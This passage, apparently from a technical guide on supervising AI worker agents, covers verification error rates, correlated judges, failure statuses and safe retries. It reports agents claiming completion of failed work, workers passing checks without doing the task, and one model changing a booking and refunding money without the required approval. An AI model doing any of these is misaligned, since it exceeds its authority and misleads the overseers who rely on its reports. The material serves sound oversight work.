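| Suitable for | Quick checks, or costly mistakes | Many similar results with moderate risk | Slow or unrepeatable checks, if the worker can't write the log and mistakes are easy to undo |

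A rough rule is to rerun a check if $p \times L > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the logged pass is false and a rerun would reveal it, $L$ is the loss from accepting the wrong result, and $c$ is the cost of the rerun. Suppose a wrong tax rule would cost $2,000 in refunds and staff time. If the 42 tests cost 2 cents to run, a rerun pays for itself even if only one log in 100,000 is false. If the check were a day of measurements costing $500, a rerun would be justified only if the supervisor thought the log had more than a 25% chance of being false.

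A supervisor that reruns only a random sample of a result's logged checks can easily miss a false one. If one of 20 checks is false and the supervisor reruns five at random, it has a 25% chance of finding the false one. With four false checks, the chance of finding at least one rises to 72%. The supervisor should therefore always rerun the checks that matter most, such as the new test on the old code, and choose at random only among the rest.

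Random reruns are more useful for estimating $p$ over many tasks. If 100 randomly chosen reruns all agree with the logs, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such logs are false. That estimate holds only for the same kind of worker and task, so the supervisor has to restart the count for a new model or type of job.

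## When the check itself is wrong

Rerunning a check shows whether a log is true, but it repeats any mistake in the check. If the worker's new test uses an invoice with a single tax rate, the supervisor can rerun all 42 tests on a clean machine and still learn nothing about invoices that mix two rates. A mistake in a check can cause a false accept, in which a wrong result passes, or a false reject, in which a correct one fails.

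### Two error rates

Suppose a supervisor has put 100 fixes to the invoice program through the same check, and a careful reviewer later works out which of them were correct:

| | Check accepts | Check refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fixes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong fixes | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong results that the check accepts, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct results that it rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. A supervisor needs both numbers, because a check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

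How far to trust an accepted result also depends on the worker. In the table, 5 of the 81 accepted fixes are wrong, about 6%. If a weaker worker got only 20 of 100 fixes right, the same check would accept 19 correct fixes and 20 wrong ones. In general,

$$\text{share of accepted results that are correct} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

where $p$ is the share of results that are correct before the check, $T$ is the share of correct results that the check accepts, and $F$ is the false-accept rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that this value is also a ceiling: on a given task, further attempts can't raise the chance of a correct final result above it if the supervisor chooses at random among the accepted ones.

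### Exact enforcement of a bad rule

Sometimes the program applies its rule incorrectly. Suppose the supervisor's program tests whether a changed file is in the invoice module by checking that its path begins with `invoice`. It would let through a change to `invoice_archive/export.py`, which belongs to a different module. A programmer could find this fault by comparing the program with the rule as written.

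In other cases the program applies the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't match what the supervisor wanted. The definition of done for the invoice fix requires every existing test to pass. If one of those tests required the wrongly rounded total of 3 cents, the check would reject every correct fix. Comparing the program with the rule wouldn't reveal this error, because the two agree. Somebody has to compare the check's verdicts with an independent judgement of the results.

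MATRIX, the program Jesus Salas built to check receipts, has had both faults. It failed to apply the rule when the revised answer got past its final check. Study 6 in *Correct Is Not Governed* found a much more persistent problem in a rule that MATRIX applied exactly.

The rule concerned packets, the sets of policy documents that a model receives before it makes a decision. If a packet lacks a kind of document that the rule requires, MATRIX blocks any confident decision and escalates the case, whatever the model proposes. Salas wrote the test packets himself. In 12 runs with incomplete packets, the model never proposed escalation, but MATRIX escalated all 12. In 120 runs with complete packets, it raised no false alarms. However, the 132 runs came from only 14 scenarios, and Salas added the rules for the complete packets after seeing the results for the incomplete ones.

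For Study 6, AI agents working in separate contexts assembled 30 new packets. Two other agents, which had no access to the rule, judged whether each packet was complete, and a third made the final decision. The two reviewers agreed on 26 of the 30. MATRIX then applied its rule:

| Reviewers' judgement | MATRIX accepts | MATRIX refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (23 packets) | 0 | 23 |
| Complete (7 packets) | 0 | 7 |

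The false-accept rate was 0% and the false-reject rate was 100%. Overall accuracy was 23 out of 30, or 76.7%, the same score a program would get by rejecting every packet without opening it.

Salas then tried a repair he calls semantic normalization, presumably meant to stop differences in wording from counting as missing documents. With this repair, MATRIX again refused all 20 incomplete packets in a separate set of 40, but it accepted only 3 of the 20 complete ones. Salas had assembled this set after the original 30 packets were exposed, so he treats the result as a diagnostic, not a new test of the rule.

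The same author wrote both the packets and the rules behind the earlier perfect scores. Someone who expects a document labelled "data-protection policy" will tend to include one, while another author might put the same policy in a chapter of the staff handbook. MATRIX would enforce the label requirement just as exactly in both cases. Salas doesn't establish that labels were the cause, and the poor result of the repair suggests that wording was at most part of it. His main conclusion, that exact enforcement makes a rule's wrong verdicts as repeatable as its right ones, doesn't depend on the cause.

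The rule refused all seven complete packets. Seven is a small sample, but this result would be very unlikely if the rule generally accepted more than about 40% of such packets. A stronger objection is that the reviewers who judged the packets complete were also AI agents. They may have been too lenient, so the refusals could have been correct. Salas concedes that the reviewers were not independent experts, but he still considers the result sufficient to reject any general claim that his rule recognises completeness.

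### Warnings that are nearly always wrong

The advisory checker that Nguyen and Tran tested also flagged too much. Only 2 of its 518 warnings were right. They call this share (0.39%) the checker's "blocked precision" and calculate it over every prediction of "blocked" or "risky".

Blocked precision depends heavily on how many results deserve to be blocked, so it is not the same as one minus the false-reject rate. Only two results in these records deserved blocking, and the checker flagged both. If it had wrongly flagged just 1% of the sound results, it would still have raised about 20 false alarms, and only 2 of its roughly 22 warnings would have been right. But it flagged a quarter of all 2,044 results, and the rarity of bad results can't explain that.

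If all of the other 516 warnings were mistakes, the false-reject rate was about 25%. But some may have been justified, because 496 of the 2,044 samples had no comparable final outcome and nobody outside the project reviewed the flagged cases. Nguyen and Tran propose having reviewers judge a sample of blocked cases without knowing what the checker decided.

In the same evaluation, the checker agreed with the system's rules in 98.58% of the cases that had a comparable outcome. A supervisor that saw only this figure might reasonably have given the checker the power to block.

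### Checking the steps or the final state

A rule can also fail by checking how the worker did the job when the supervisor cares about the outcome. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a system for testing agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing hotel bookings and updating insurance claims. Each of 12 models attempted every task 20 times, with fresh records each time, because a single success can be luck. GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of its attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks.

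In one task, a traveller asks for a quiet room. The agent has to get the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. A check on the steps might require four tool calls in a fixed order: look up the booking, look up the customer, change the booking, update the ticket. It would reject an agent that opened the ticket first, skipped the unnecessary customer lookup or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, though each of these agents could still do the job. ThinkingBox instead compares all the final records with what they should be, so it accepts any route to the right result and catches changes that nobody asked for.

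A record of the steps can also make failed work look finished. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* analyses 121,680 attempts, of which 79,853 failed the check on the final state. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had called a tool that changes records, the last tool response showed no error, and the final message signalled completion. A supervisor that accepted work on those three signs would have had a false-accept rate of 67.24%. The database was wrong in 98.95% of the failures, sometimes in several ways at once:

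- 77.61% had a wrong value in some field;
- 43.30% had a change that nobody had requested;
- 25.36% lacked a required change.

These figures take ThinkingBox's own check as the truth, and the tasks and users are synthetic, so the rates may differ in real offices.

A final-state check can pass bad work if it expects the wrong final state. In another task, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that it was done. ThinkingBox marked those attempts as failures because the expected records showed the booking unchanged. A check based only on the traveller's request could have passed all 15.

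Some requirements don't show up in the records. The agent in the quiet-room task has to tell the traveller that the room is subject to availability, and it can phrase this in many ways. ThinkingBox asks a language model only whether the agent said this, and checks the rest with ordinary code. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, reports that 30 of the 507 tasks include such questions. Reading confidential files on the way to a correct result may also leave no trace in the final state, so a supervisor that prohibits this has to inspect the worker's steps. Microsoft likewise keeps checks on tool calls for tasks that require or forbid a particular action.

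For the invoice fix, the final state matters most. The supervisor should test what the program charges and which files differ. It doesn't need to check whether the worker opened `invoice/tax.py` before `invoice/pdf.py`.

### Stronger workers and judges that share mistakes

A check that worked for one model can perform much worse for a better one. Iyengar shows this with HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems with a basic set of tests and a larger set called HumanEval+. A program that passes the basic tests but fails the larger set counts as a false accept. Across 17 models, the false-accept rate rose almost in step with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The same pattern appeared among 10 models on a second benchmark. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are poor estimates for current workers, but they show how much the rate can change when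 the tests stay the same.

A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that a short set of tests leaves out. The test with a single tax rate would catch a worker that forgot to round, but not one that rounded wrongly only when rates were mixed.

The stronger worker can still be the better choice. Suppose the weak model gets 10 of 100 programs right, the strong one gets 90 right, and the tests accept every correct program. At the rates above, the tests would also accept about 1.4 wrong programs from the weak model and about 3 from the strong one, which is 12% and 3% of all the programs accepted from each. But a supervisor that applied the weak model's 1.5% rate to the strong model would expect a wrong program to pass the tests about once in 700 attempts, when the real figure would be about once in 30.

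Some checks give a score and accept anything above a threshold. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on answers to mathematics problems from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the thresholds to accept 90% of each Llama model's correct answers, only 9 of the 19 still did so, about as many as expected by chance. An ordinary pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so the supervisor has to add better tests.

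Another common answer is to ask more judges, but how much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more of them. In fact, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were, because the judges all tended to believe the same plausible errors.

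A majority vote then helps very little. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judge calls accepts. On a given task, going from one call to $k$ makes accepted answers less trustworthy if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

On the mathematics problems, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose more in relative terms, but final success barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. This improved the success rate by 3.3 percentage points when the judges chose among 16 candidate answers. A supervisor therefore needs to test extra judges on its own kind of task to know whether they are worth paying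 for.

Judges also reject correct work. In Iyengar's data on agents that repair real software, a language model rated each patch. With one attempt per problem, discarding patches rated below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were correct and there was nothing to replace them.

### Reducing the errors

Workers can also satisfy a check without doing the task, as a 2026 DeepMind study of 100 proving agents found. Tests the worker hasn't seen make this harder and also catch honest mistakes that the visible tests miss. In the invoice example, the supervisor could hold back a dozen invoices with mixed tax rates, discounts and credit notes, then run the delivered program on them.

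Hidden tests have to stay within the definition of done. If one of the invoices is in yen and the task never mentioned currencies without cents, the test may reject a sound fix over a requirement that nobody stated. Hidden tests also become known over time, because a useful refusal has to include a reason such as "fails when an invoice has two tax rates", which reveals the test to the worker. The supervisor can keep the condition and change the amounts, but eventually it needs new cases. Letting workers run the real checks as often as they like, as Trellis does for proofs, would therefore be much riskier if the checks were a handful of sample invoices.

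Having someone else write the check addresses the problem that Study 6 exposed. Salas recommends that separate people or organisations write the policy, turn it into a machine-readable rule, produce the test cases and judge them. He also wants each rule tested on both complete and incomplete cases, and on new cases whenever someone changes the rule after seeing the answers. He hasn't tried this, and it would be expensive for small tasks. Having a second model write the tests is cheaper, but the eight judges show that different models can miss the same problem. For the tax rule, an hour with an accountant would probably help more than adding several models.

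People can also review a sample of past verdicts, as long as they look at refusals as well as acceptances. Suppose a supervisor has accepted 900 results and refused 100, and a person reviews 50 from each group. Among the accepted results 2 are wrong, and among the refused results 20 are correct. Scaled up, that gives:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 864 | 40 |
| Wrong results | 36 | 60 |

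The check accepted 36 of 96 wrong results, a false-accept rate of 37.5%, even though only 4% of the accepted results are wrong. It also rejected 40 of 904 correct results, a false-reject rate of 4.4%. A reviewer who looked only at accepted work could not have calculated either rate. Both are rough estimates, because with 2 errors in a sample of 50, the number of wrong results among the 900 accepted could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 120. A supervisor that needs a precise false-accept rate therefore needs a much larger sample.

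Human review can also show which of a checker's verdicts to trust. Li and colleagues had two language models judge whether 19,390 replies from ThinkingBox's simulated users were grounded, and two people reviewed 120 of those judgements. The reviewers strongly supported the "grounded" labels but confirmed far fewer of the "ungrounded" ones. Nguyen and Tran's checker was also more reliable when it approved work than when it gave a warning.

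Finally, the supervisor has to measure the rates again when a model changes. Iyengar does this with a pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task on a set of tasks with known answers. It helps to measure easy and hard tasks separately, because judges' error rates vary with difficulty. On the science questions, a forecast that used one average rate for all tasks predicted a gain of 7.3 points from the extra judge calls, more than twice the actual 3.3. If only the judge is new, the supervisor can test it on results that people have already reviewed. If the worker is new, people have to review new results, because the old ones contain only the old worker's mistakes.

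## Failure statuses, causes and the response each calls for

When an invoice fix rightly fails a check, the supervisor has to choose what to do next, and a status of only "failed" is little help. The worker may have written wrong code, run out of turns, lacked a password or followed an ambiguous instruction. Sending the work back for repair makes sense if the code was wrong, but if the instruction was ambiguous, the worker would probably guess again.

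### Four questions about a failure

A useful failure record states separately how the run ended, what the worker reports, what the supervisor decided and what caused the problem:

| Invoice case | How the run ended | Worker's report | Supervisor's verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax is wrong when an invoice has two rates | Normally | Complete | Refused | Mistake in the code |
| The task gives no rounding rule and the worker guesses wrong | Normally | Complete | Refused | Gap in the task |
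| The rounding is right but the new test is missing | At the turn limit | None | Refused | Too few turns |
| The worker can't log in to the test server | Normally | Blocked | None yet | Missing access |

The top two rows differ only in the cause, but they need different responses. The surrounding program can usually record how the run ended, and the worker and supervisor supply the next two answers. Finding the cause often takes some investigation.

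*The Status block contract*, one software project's documentation for its coding agents, separates a worker's status from any verdict on the work. Each worker starts its report with "complete", "blocked", "failed" or "incomplete", and gives a one-line reason for anything other than "complete", such as reaching its limit of 200 tool calls after 18 of 22 items. A reviewing agent gives its verdict in a separate field, so it can report "complete" for its own run and still request changes to the code. Before this rule, a worker could crash halfway and leave a file on disk, which the supervisor would pass to the next phase as a success. The project has published no measurements of whether the rule helped.

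### Seven statuses

Agent systems don't share a standard vocabulary. A workable set for one attempt at a task has seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The attempt produced everything the task asked for | The worker returns the rounding fix, the new test and a full receipt |
| Partial | Some of the result is usable and some is missing | The rounding is fixed, but the worker hasn't written the test |
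| Blocked | The work can't continue until somebody supplies something | The worker needs to know whether to round each line or the total |
| Failed | The attempt ended without a usable result | The worker tried two changes, both broke other tests, and it undid them |
| Cancelled | Somebody stopped the attempt | The company decides to replace the invoice program |
| Skipped | The supervisor deliberately didn't start the task | A planned task to correct the PDF is no longer needed, because the rounding fix covered it |
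| Unknown | The records don't show what happened | The worker's machine restarts after it saves `tax.py` and before it reports |

A worker can choose most of these statuses itself, but its "success" is only a claim. The surrounding program has to assign "unknown", since a worker that has vanished can't report anything.

Systems treat a missing status differently. *The Status block contract* counts it as a failure and stops. In Hua's system, a run interrupted by a restart shows as unknown. Both policies keep unproven work from advancing, but "unknown" is the better record because it prompts the supervisor to check the files before reassigning the task.

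### The four verification outcomes

Nguyen and Tran use a shorter list for what happens when a verifier examines a claim. In simplified form, their system tests the possibilities in this order:

$$
\text{outcome} =
\begin{cases}
\text{success} & \text{if every acceptance condition holds} \\
\text{skipped} & \text{otherwise, if the next step is still undecided} \\
\text{blocked} & \text{otherwise, if the work is recoverable} \\
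\text{failed} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The outcome is "blocked" if the invoice receipt lacks the result of running the new test on the old code, because somebody can still run that test. The outcome is "failed" if the rounding can only be fixed by changing a shared module that the task puts off limits. "Failed" means that the work can't safely continue within its present scope, though it might still succeed under a different task.

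"Skipped" here means that the verifier ran and didn't accept the claim, but the system has not yet decided whether to attempt recovery or stop. Nguyen and Tran include this outcome so that such cases aren't treated as missing data.

Besides the successes, the records contain eight blocked claims, one failure, no skipped claims and one event with no outcome. All eight blocked claims came from the 17 production events, so almost half of the checks on production work ended in a block, even though the overall success share was 99.5%. With only 17 events, the true rate could be very different, but it would be unwise to design a supervisor on the assumption that blocks are rare.

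The system also publishes a simpler flag, "accepted" or "withheld". "Withheld" covers blocked, failed and skipped claims, so a supervisor that reads only this flag can't tell whether to ask for a missing test result or abandon the approach.

### Task states in A2A and MCP

Two widely used protocols define their own task states, which mostly describe how a request is progressing. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different developers give each other tasks. It reached version 1.0 in 2026 under the Linux Foundation, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines an extension for slow tool calls. The tool's server returns a task number, and the caller checks the status until the work ends. Tasks was an experimental feature until the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 made it an official extension, according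 to Vaswani (2026) in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*.

The A2A states below come from Google Cloud's *REST Resource* and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, two reference pages for Google's implementation:

| Situation | A2A | MCP Tasks | Nguyen and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting or running | Submitted, working | Working | No outcome yet |
| Needs an answer | Input required | Input required | Blocked, if a claim was made |
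| Needs a login | Authentication required | No separate state | Blocked, if a claim was made |
| Ended normally | Completed | Completed | Any of the four |
| Ended with an error | Failed | Completed or failed | Blocked or failed |
| Worker declined the task | Rejected | No separate state | No separate outcome |
| Stopped on request | Canceled | Cancelled | No separate outcome |
| State not known | Unspecified | No separate state | Outcome missing |

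Neither protocol has a state for partial work or for a result that the supervisor has refused, so a supervisor that uses either one needs its own field for the verdict.

The most dangerous entry in the table is "completed" for a call that ended with an error. MCP uses "failed" only when the exchange of messages breaks down. If the tool runs and returns a result marked as an error, the task counts as completed. Suppose the invoice worker calls a tool that runs the 42 tests, and the tool returns an error because it can't find the test database. The MCP status is "completed" although no test has run, so the supervisor also has to check the result for an error mark.

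This rule is also new. An earlier version of Model Context Protocol's C# library counted the same result as "failed", but the second version counts it as "completed". A supervisor written for the old rule could therefore start accepting errors after an update, even if its own code hasn't changed.

Information can also get lost between systems. In A2A, Google Cloud defines "rejected" to mean that the agent has decided, at the start or later, not to do the task. Corti, a company whose agents use A2A, reports "rejected" and "authentication required" correctly over one type of connection, but over another it reports both as "failed" and puts the explanation in a text message. If the invoice worker needed a login, a supervisor using the second type of connection would see a failed task instead of a paused one.

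A task may still finish after a supervisor asks to cancel it, because an MCP server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work. A supervisor that cancels the invoice fix should check the files before it assigns the task to anyone else.

### The four-way failure arbiter

None of these states identifies the cause of a failure. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, describe a component that tries to do so, which they call a failure arbiter. They work at HireNimbus, a company that builds and maintains software for small service firms. In their system, one agent turns a request into a contract, which is a detailed specification with rules and acceptance criteria. Another agent writes code from the contract, and a third writes tests from it without seeing the code. When a test fails, the arbiter assigns the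 failure to one of four classes:

| Class | Invoice case | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The contract says to round on the total, but the code rounds each line | Fix the code and keep the failing test for later versions |
| Gap in the specification | The contract omits credit notes, and the code handles them wrongly | Add the rule to the contract or its template, then try again |
| Noise | The tests fail because the test machine lacks a library | Correct the tests or the system that runs them |
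| Ambiguous contract | The contract says "round to the nearest cent" but not at which step. The code rounds each line and the test expects rounding on the total | Choose one reading, rewrite the contract and restart the coding |

In the ambiguous case, both agents followed the contract, so asking for a repair would treat the tester's guess as the requirement. If that guess were wrong, the worker would replace correct code with incorrect code that passes the tests.

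Gaps and ambiguities are hard to tell apart, because a contract that omits a rule usually allows several readings. Confusing the two does little harm, since both corrections start with the contract, but mistaking either for a bug does more.

The evidence comes from three to four weeks of use at HireNimbus. The system implemented 17 features, including payments, scheduling and six websites, and caught five bugs or gaps before the merge. There was no comparison group, and Sengupta and colleagues don't report how many failures fell into each class or how often the arbiter chose correctly. People still classify the failures that the arbiter can't reliably resolve.

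Such an arbiter can only classify errors that make a test fail, as their payments feature shows. The server code passed its tests in the second cycle, but it later turned out that final invoices didn't deduct deposits customers had paid outside the payment service, and that discounts weren't applied correctly. The contract covered neither case, so both errors were gaps in the specification. The tests came from the same contract, so none of them failed.

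Other problems didn't fit the four classes well. Work on the mobile app hit library and environment faults that the automated pipeline couldn't classify, and a person had to step in. One bug fix never succeeded because the relevant files were large and poorly documented. Classifying that failure as a bug would only send the same task back to a worker that can't handle it.

### Where a defect arose, what missed it and where it was fixed

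A single field for the cause can also mislead. Suppose the invoice worker deletes the rounding line after its tests have passed, the surrounding program doesn't compare version codes, and a customer gets a wrong bill. A developer then adds the comparison. Hua would record three facts:

- **origin:** the worker's run, where the deletion happened;
- **control gap:** the surrounding program, which should have caught the old test results;
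- **fix:** the surrounding program, which now compares versions.

If there were only one field, somebody would probably enter "surrounding program", because that is what the developer changed. The records would then undercount workers' mistakes. Hua's rule is that a missing check never changes the origin, and a later revision adds that where the fix was made is never evidence of the origin.

Hua also allows a failure to be blamed on the environment only if the same code behaves differently when nothing but the environment changes, or if the fault, such as a full disk or an exceeded quota, is named in the record. If the old code fails in the same way, that shows only that the failure is not new. By this standard, Hua lists the origin of the failures in the two sandboxes described earlier as undetermined. The control gap was a missing check of the environment before the run, and the fix was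 a script that performs one.

To test the method, Hua had two instances of one family of language models classify 20 incidents from published papers, working separately from short descriptions:

| Question | Coders agreed | Neither could give a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the defect arise? | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Which control missed it? | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Where was it fixed? | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

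For the last question, the 13 include incidents where no fix was made or recorded. In half of all the answer pairs, both coders gave indefinite answers, so much of their agreement is only that the description gave too little information. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 10 of 11 origins, 10 of 11 control gaps and all 6 fixes. These are good figures, but similar models may make the same mistakes, and nobody has tested whether the classification leads to better repairs.

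Of the 18 incidents in Hua's own records, 10 arose in the software that coordinates runs, 5 in machines and services, and 2 inside a run; the origin of 1 is undetermined. For 10 of the 18, the records don't show which control should have caught the defect. Hua alone classified the incidents, and most of the records come from platform maintenance, so the shares are weak evidence about agent failures in general.

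A supervisor needs to allow "undetermined" as a cause of failure and to save the evidence, including the code version, the environment and each test result, while it still exists.

### From cause to response

Combining the arbiter's classes with the problems that fall outside them gives a longer list of responses:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the work | A sound check fails and the task is clear | Ask for a repair |
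| Temporary fault | The record names a timeout or a brief outage | Rerun unchanged |
| Lasting fault in the environment | A library, password or quota is missing | Fix the environment, then rerun |
| Missing or ambiguous requirement | Two different results could satisfy the task | Rewrite the task |
| Wrong check | A correct result fails it | Correct the check and apply it to the same work |
| Worker not suited to the task | The task and environment are sound, but the same kind of error returns | Change the worker or divide the task |
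| Harmful change already in use | Customers or other tasks are affected | Roll back, then look for the cause |
| Unknown cause, or a decision beyond the supervisor's authority | The evidence doesn't settle it | Escalate to a higher supervisor or a person |

Nobody has tested this set of responses as a whole. Several rows can apply at once. For example, if the wrong tax rule has reached customers, the supervisor may have to roll back the program, ask an accountant which rule is right and then rewrite the task.

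A supervisor can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the new invoice test fails on c07be95, the supervisor can run the same version on a second machine. If the test passes there, that suggests a problem with the environment, though a flaky test could produce the same pattern. The supervisor can also give the task text to another agent and ask what the tax on the sample invoice should be. If that agent answers 3 cents and the test expects 4, the task may need rewriting before anyone changes the code.

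A worker can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability to write code. Hua tried three coding-agent programs in disposable projects. One failed twice because it had exhausted a resource limit. After Hua switched its model, it returned one result in an invalid format and then two correct ones. Another failed twice because of a regional block on the service, then succeeded in its only run with a different model. A supervisor that ranked workers by their first two attempts would have dropped both.

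Nguyen and Tran put possible rollbacks in a queue for a person to review. A rollback can follow a failed check on high-risk work, a successful challenge to a result, or the discovery of weak evidence after the worker has made its claim. It ends in a state that has been checked and found safe, but they don't count this as success because the original task is still undone. Their records contain no real rollback, so this part of the design is untested. Restoring the old invoice program would also not recall the wrong invoices already sent.

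### A useful repair request

If the cause is a mistake in the work, the supervisor has to tell the worker what to change. Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Evidence*, describe a method from the video company Kuaishou, where agents adapt ideas from research papers to recommendation systems. Two reviewers check each result before the next step can use it:

1. One reads the result and the evidence, and returns localized objections, each about a specific unsupported statement or broken constraint.
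2. The other sees the task and what the next step needs, but not the result. It lists the required information, and the system compares that list with the result to find what is missing.

The second reviewer doesn't see the result, because a reader of a fluent report can easily overlook what it omits. The worker receives the objections and a list of what is missing, but not a corrected version. The reviewer that raises objections is instructed not to rewrite the work or suggest unrelated improvements. The revised result then goes through both checks again.

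Nguyen and Tran's system requires a recovery packet before blocked work can return to the verifier. The packet records the class of error, the signal that revealed it, the number of retries, any fallback already used, the next action and who owns the recovery. Without an owner, a task can sit untouched even when everyone knows it is blocked.

Suppose that c07be95 fails on an invoice with two tax rates, and that the worker forgot to run the new test on the old code. A repair request that combines the two designs could look like this:

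```
task               invoice-rounding, attempt 1
version checked    c07be95

unmet condition    round the tax once, on the invoice total
failure signal     two tax rates, 1.4 cents of tax at each:
                   expected 3 cents, got 2
location           invoice/tax.py, where the code adds up the rates
missing evidence   result of the new test on 8f31c2a

keep               invoice/pdf.py
                   the new test and all 41 existing tests
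error class        bug
retry count        0
fallback used      none
next action        correct the total, then run all checks again
recovery owner     the worker that wrote c07be95
```

Unlike "tests failed, please fix", this request identifies the condition the worker missed and includes an example it can reproduce. The two amounts also suggest the fault, since rounding two charges of 1.4 cents separately and then adding them gives 2 cents.

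The "keep" lines stop the worker from rewriting parts that already meet the definition of done. Those parts still need another check, because the repair creates a new version. The supervisor should also save c07be95 in case the repair makes things worse. Zhuang and colleagues had agents adapt methods from 30 papers over several rounds. In 26 cases a later round beat the first, but in 22 the last round was worse than an earlier one. Those rounds included new experiments as well as repairs, so the figures don't measure how often a repair does damage, but they are a good reason not to assume the latest version is the best.

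Their evidence on repair itself is modest. Of 15 plans for reproducing a paper's method, 11 passed the checks on the first attempt and all 15 passed within three retries. At the next step, from plan to code, the effects were uneven:

| Measure of the code | Without the repair loop | With the repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 92% | 97% |
| Observability | 67% | 100% |
| Alignment with the plan | 50% | 52% |

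Observability presumably means that the code records what later steps need to measure. The loop seems to have been good at getting workers to add missing pieces but poor at getting them to correct code that didn't follow the plan, possibly because one model, GLM-5.2, did both the work and the reviewing. A separate audit found that the 15 accepted results covered only 87.4% of the relevant passages in the source papers, so passing the checks didn't guarantee completeness. Zhuang and colleagues didn't compare localized objections with a vaguer request to try again, so the benefit of the added detail is plausible but unmeasured.

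If the result still fails at the retry limit, their system stops that line of work, returns to an earlier validated state or escalates. A record of a failed repair can still help the next worker. In one case, a component that should have switched parts of a model on and off stayed inactive through three repair attempts on four datasets. The system recorded a warning against further blind tuning and listed what to inspect instead, including how the component was initialized and whether the training signal could reach it.

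## Whether to run a failed task again, and how often

Suppose a worker uses the repaired invoice program to bill a customer. It sends a request to a billing service, waits 30 seconds and gets a timeout. If the request never arrived, the customer has no invoice and the worker should resend the request. But if only the reply got lost, resending the request will bill the customer twice.

The supervisor therefore needs to know what the first attempt did before ordering another. If it refuses the rounding fix because the tests fail, repeating the task won't send anything twice, but each new attempt is another chance for a wrong fix to pass.

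### When the first attempt may have worked

After the timeout, the worker can look for the invoice in the billing service's records. Suppose it isn't there. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three explanations: the request failed for good, it is still running, or it went through and the records are out of date. How many invoices the customer ends up with depends on the explanation and on what the worker does next:

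| Worker's next step | Request failed | Request still running | Records out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 invoice | 1 invoice | 1 invoice |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 invoice | 2 invoices | 2 invoices |
| Don't retry | 0 invoices | 1 invoice | 1 invoice |

The key in the table is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but sending one isn't. To make sending safe to repeat, the worker attaches the key, a unique code, to the first request, and the billing service stores it with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome and sends nothing.

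This works only if the service supports keys and the first request carried one. The retry must also have the same contents and arrive before the service deletes the key, which in *RetryBench* happens after 24 hours.

The key must also identify the invoice rather than the attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes keys from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. With this method, if a supervisor gave the retry to a different worker, the key would change and the service would treat the request as a new invoice. The same could happen if the retry fell into the next time period. A supervisor can avoid both problems by creating the key when it assigns the task and passing that key to every worker that attempts the task.

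Without a key, looking up the records isn't always enough. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing a request that has failed with one that will go through in an hour. Until that hour is up, the worker sees the same empty records in both cases, so it has to act the same way. If it would resend the failed request within the hour, it will also resend the slow one, and the customer will get two invoices. Waiting solves this only if the worker knows how long a request can keep running and how far the records can lag, and few services publish such limits.

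Liu and colleagues therefore accept a retry only if the original key protects it or reliable evidence shows that the first request ended without any effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result isn't enough evidence. They call any other retry unsupported, even if it turns out well.

### How agents handle timeouts

Li tested nine recent models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software releases. The study covers 25,930 episodes, and nearly all of the instructions asked the agent to carry out each action exactly once. The strongest models still caused duplicates, at rates that depended on the fault:

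| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still running at the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

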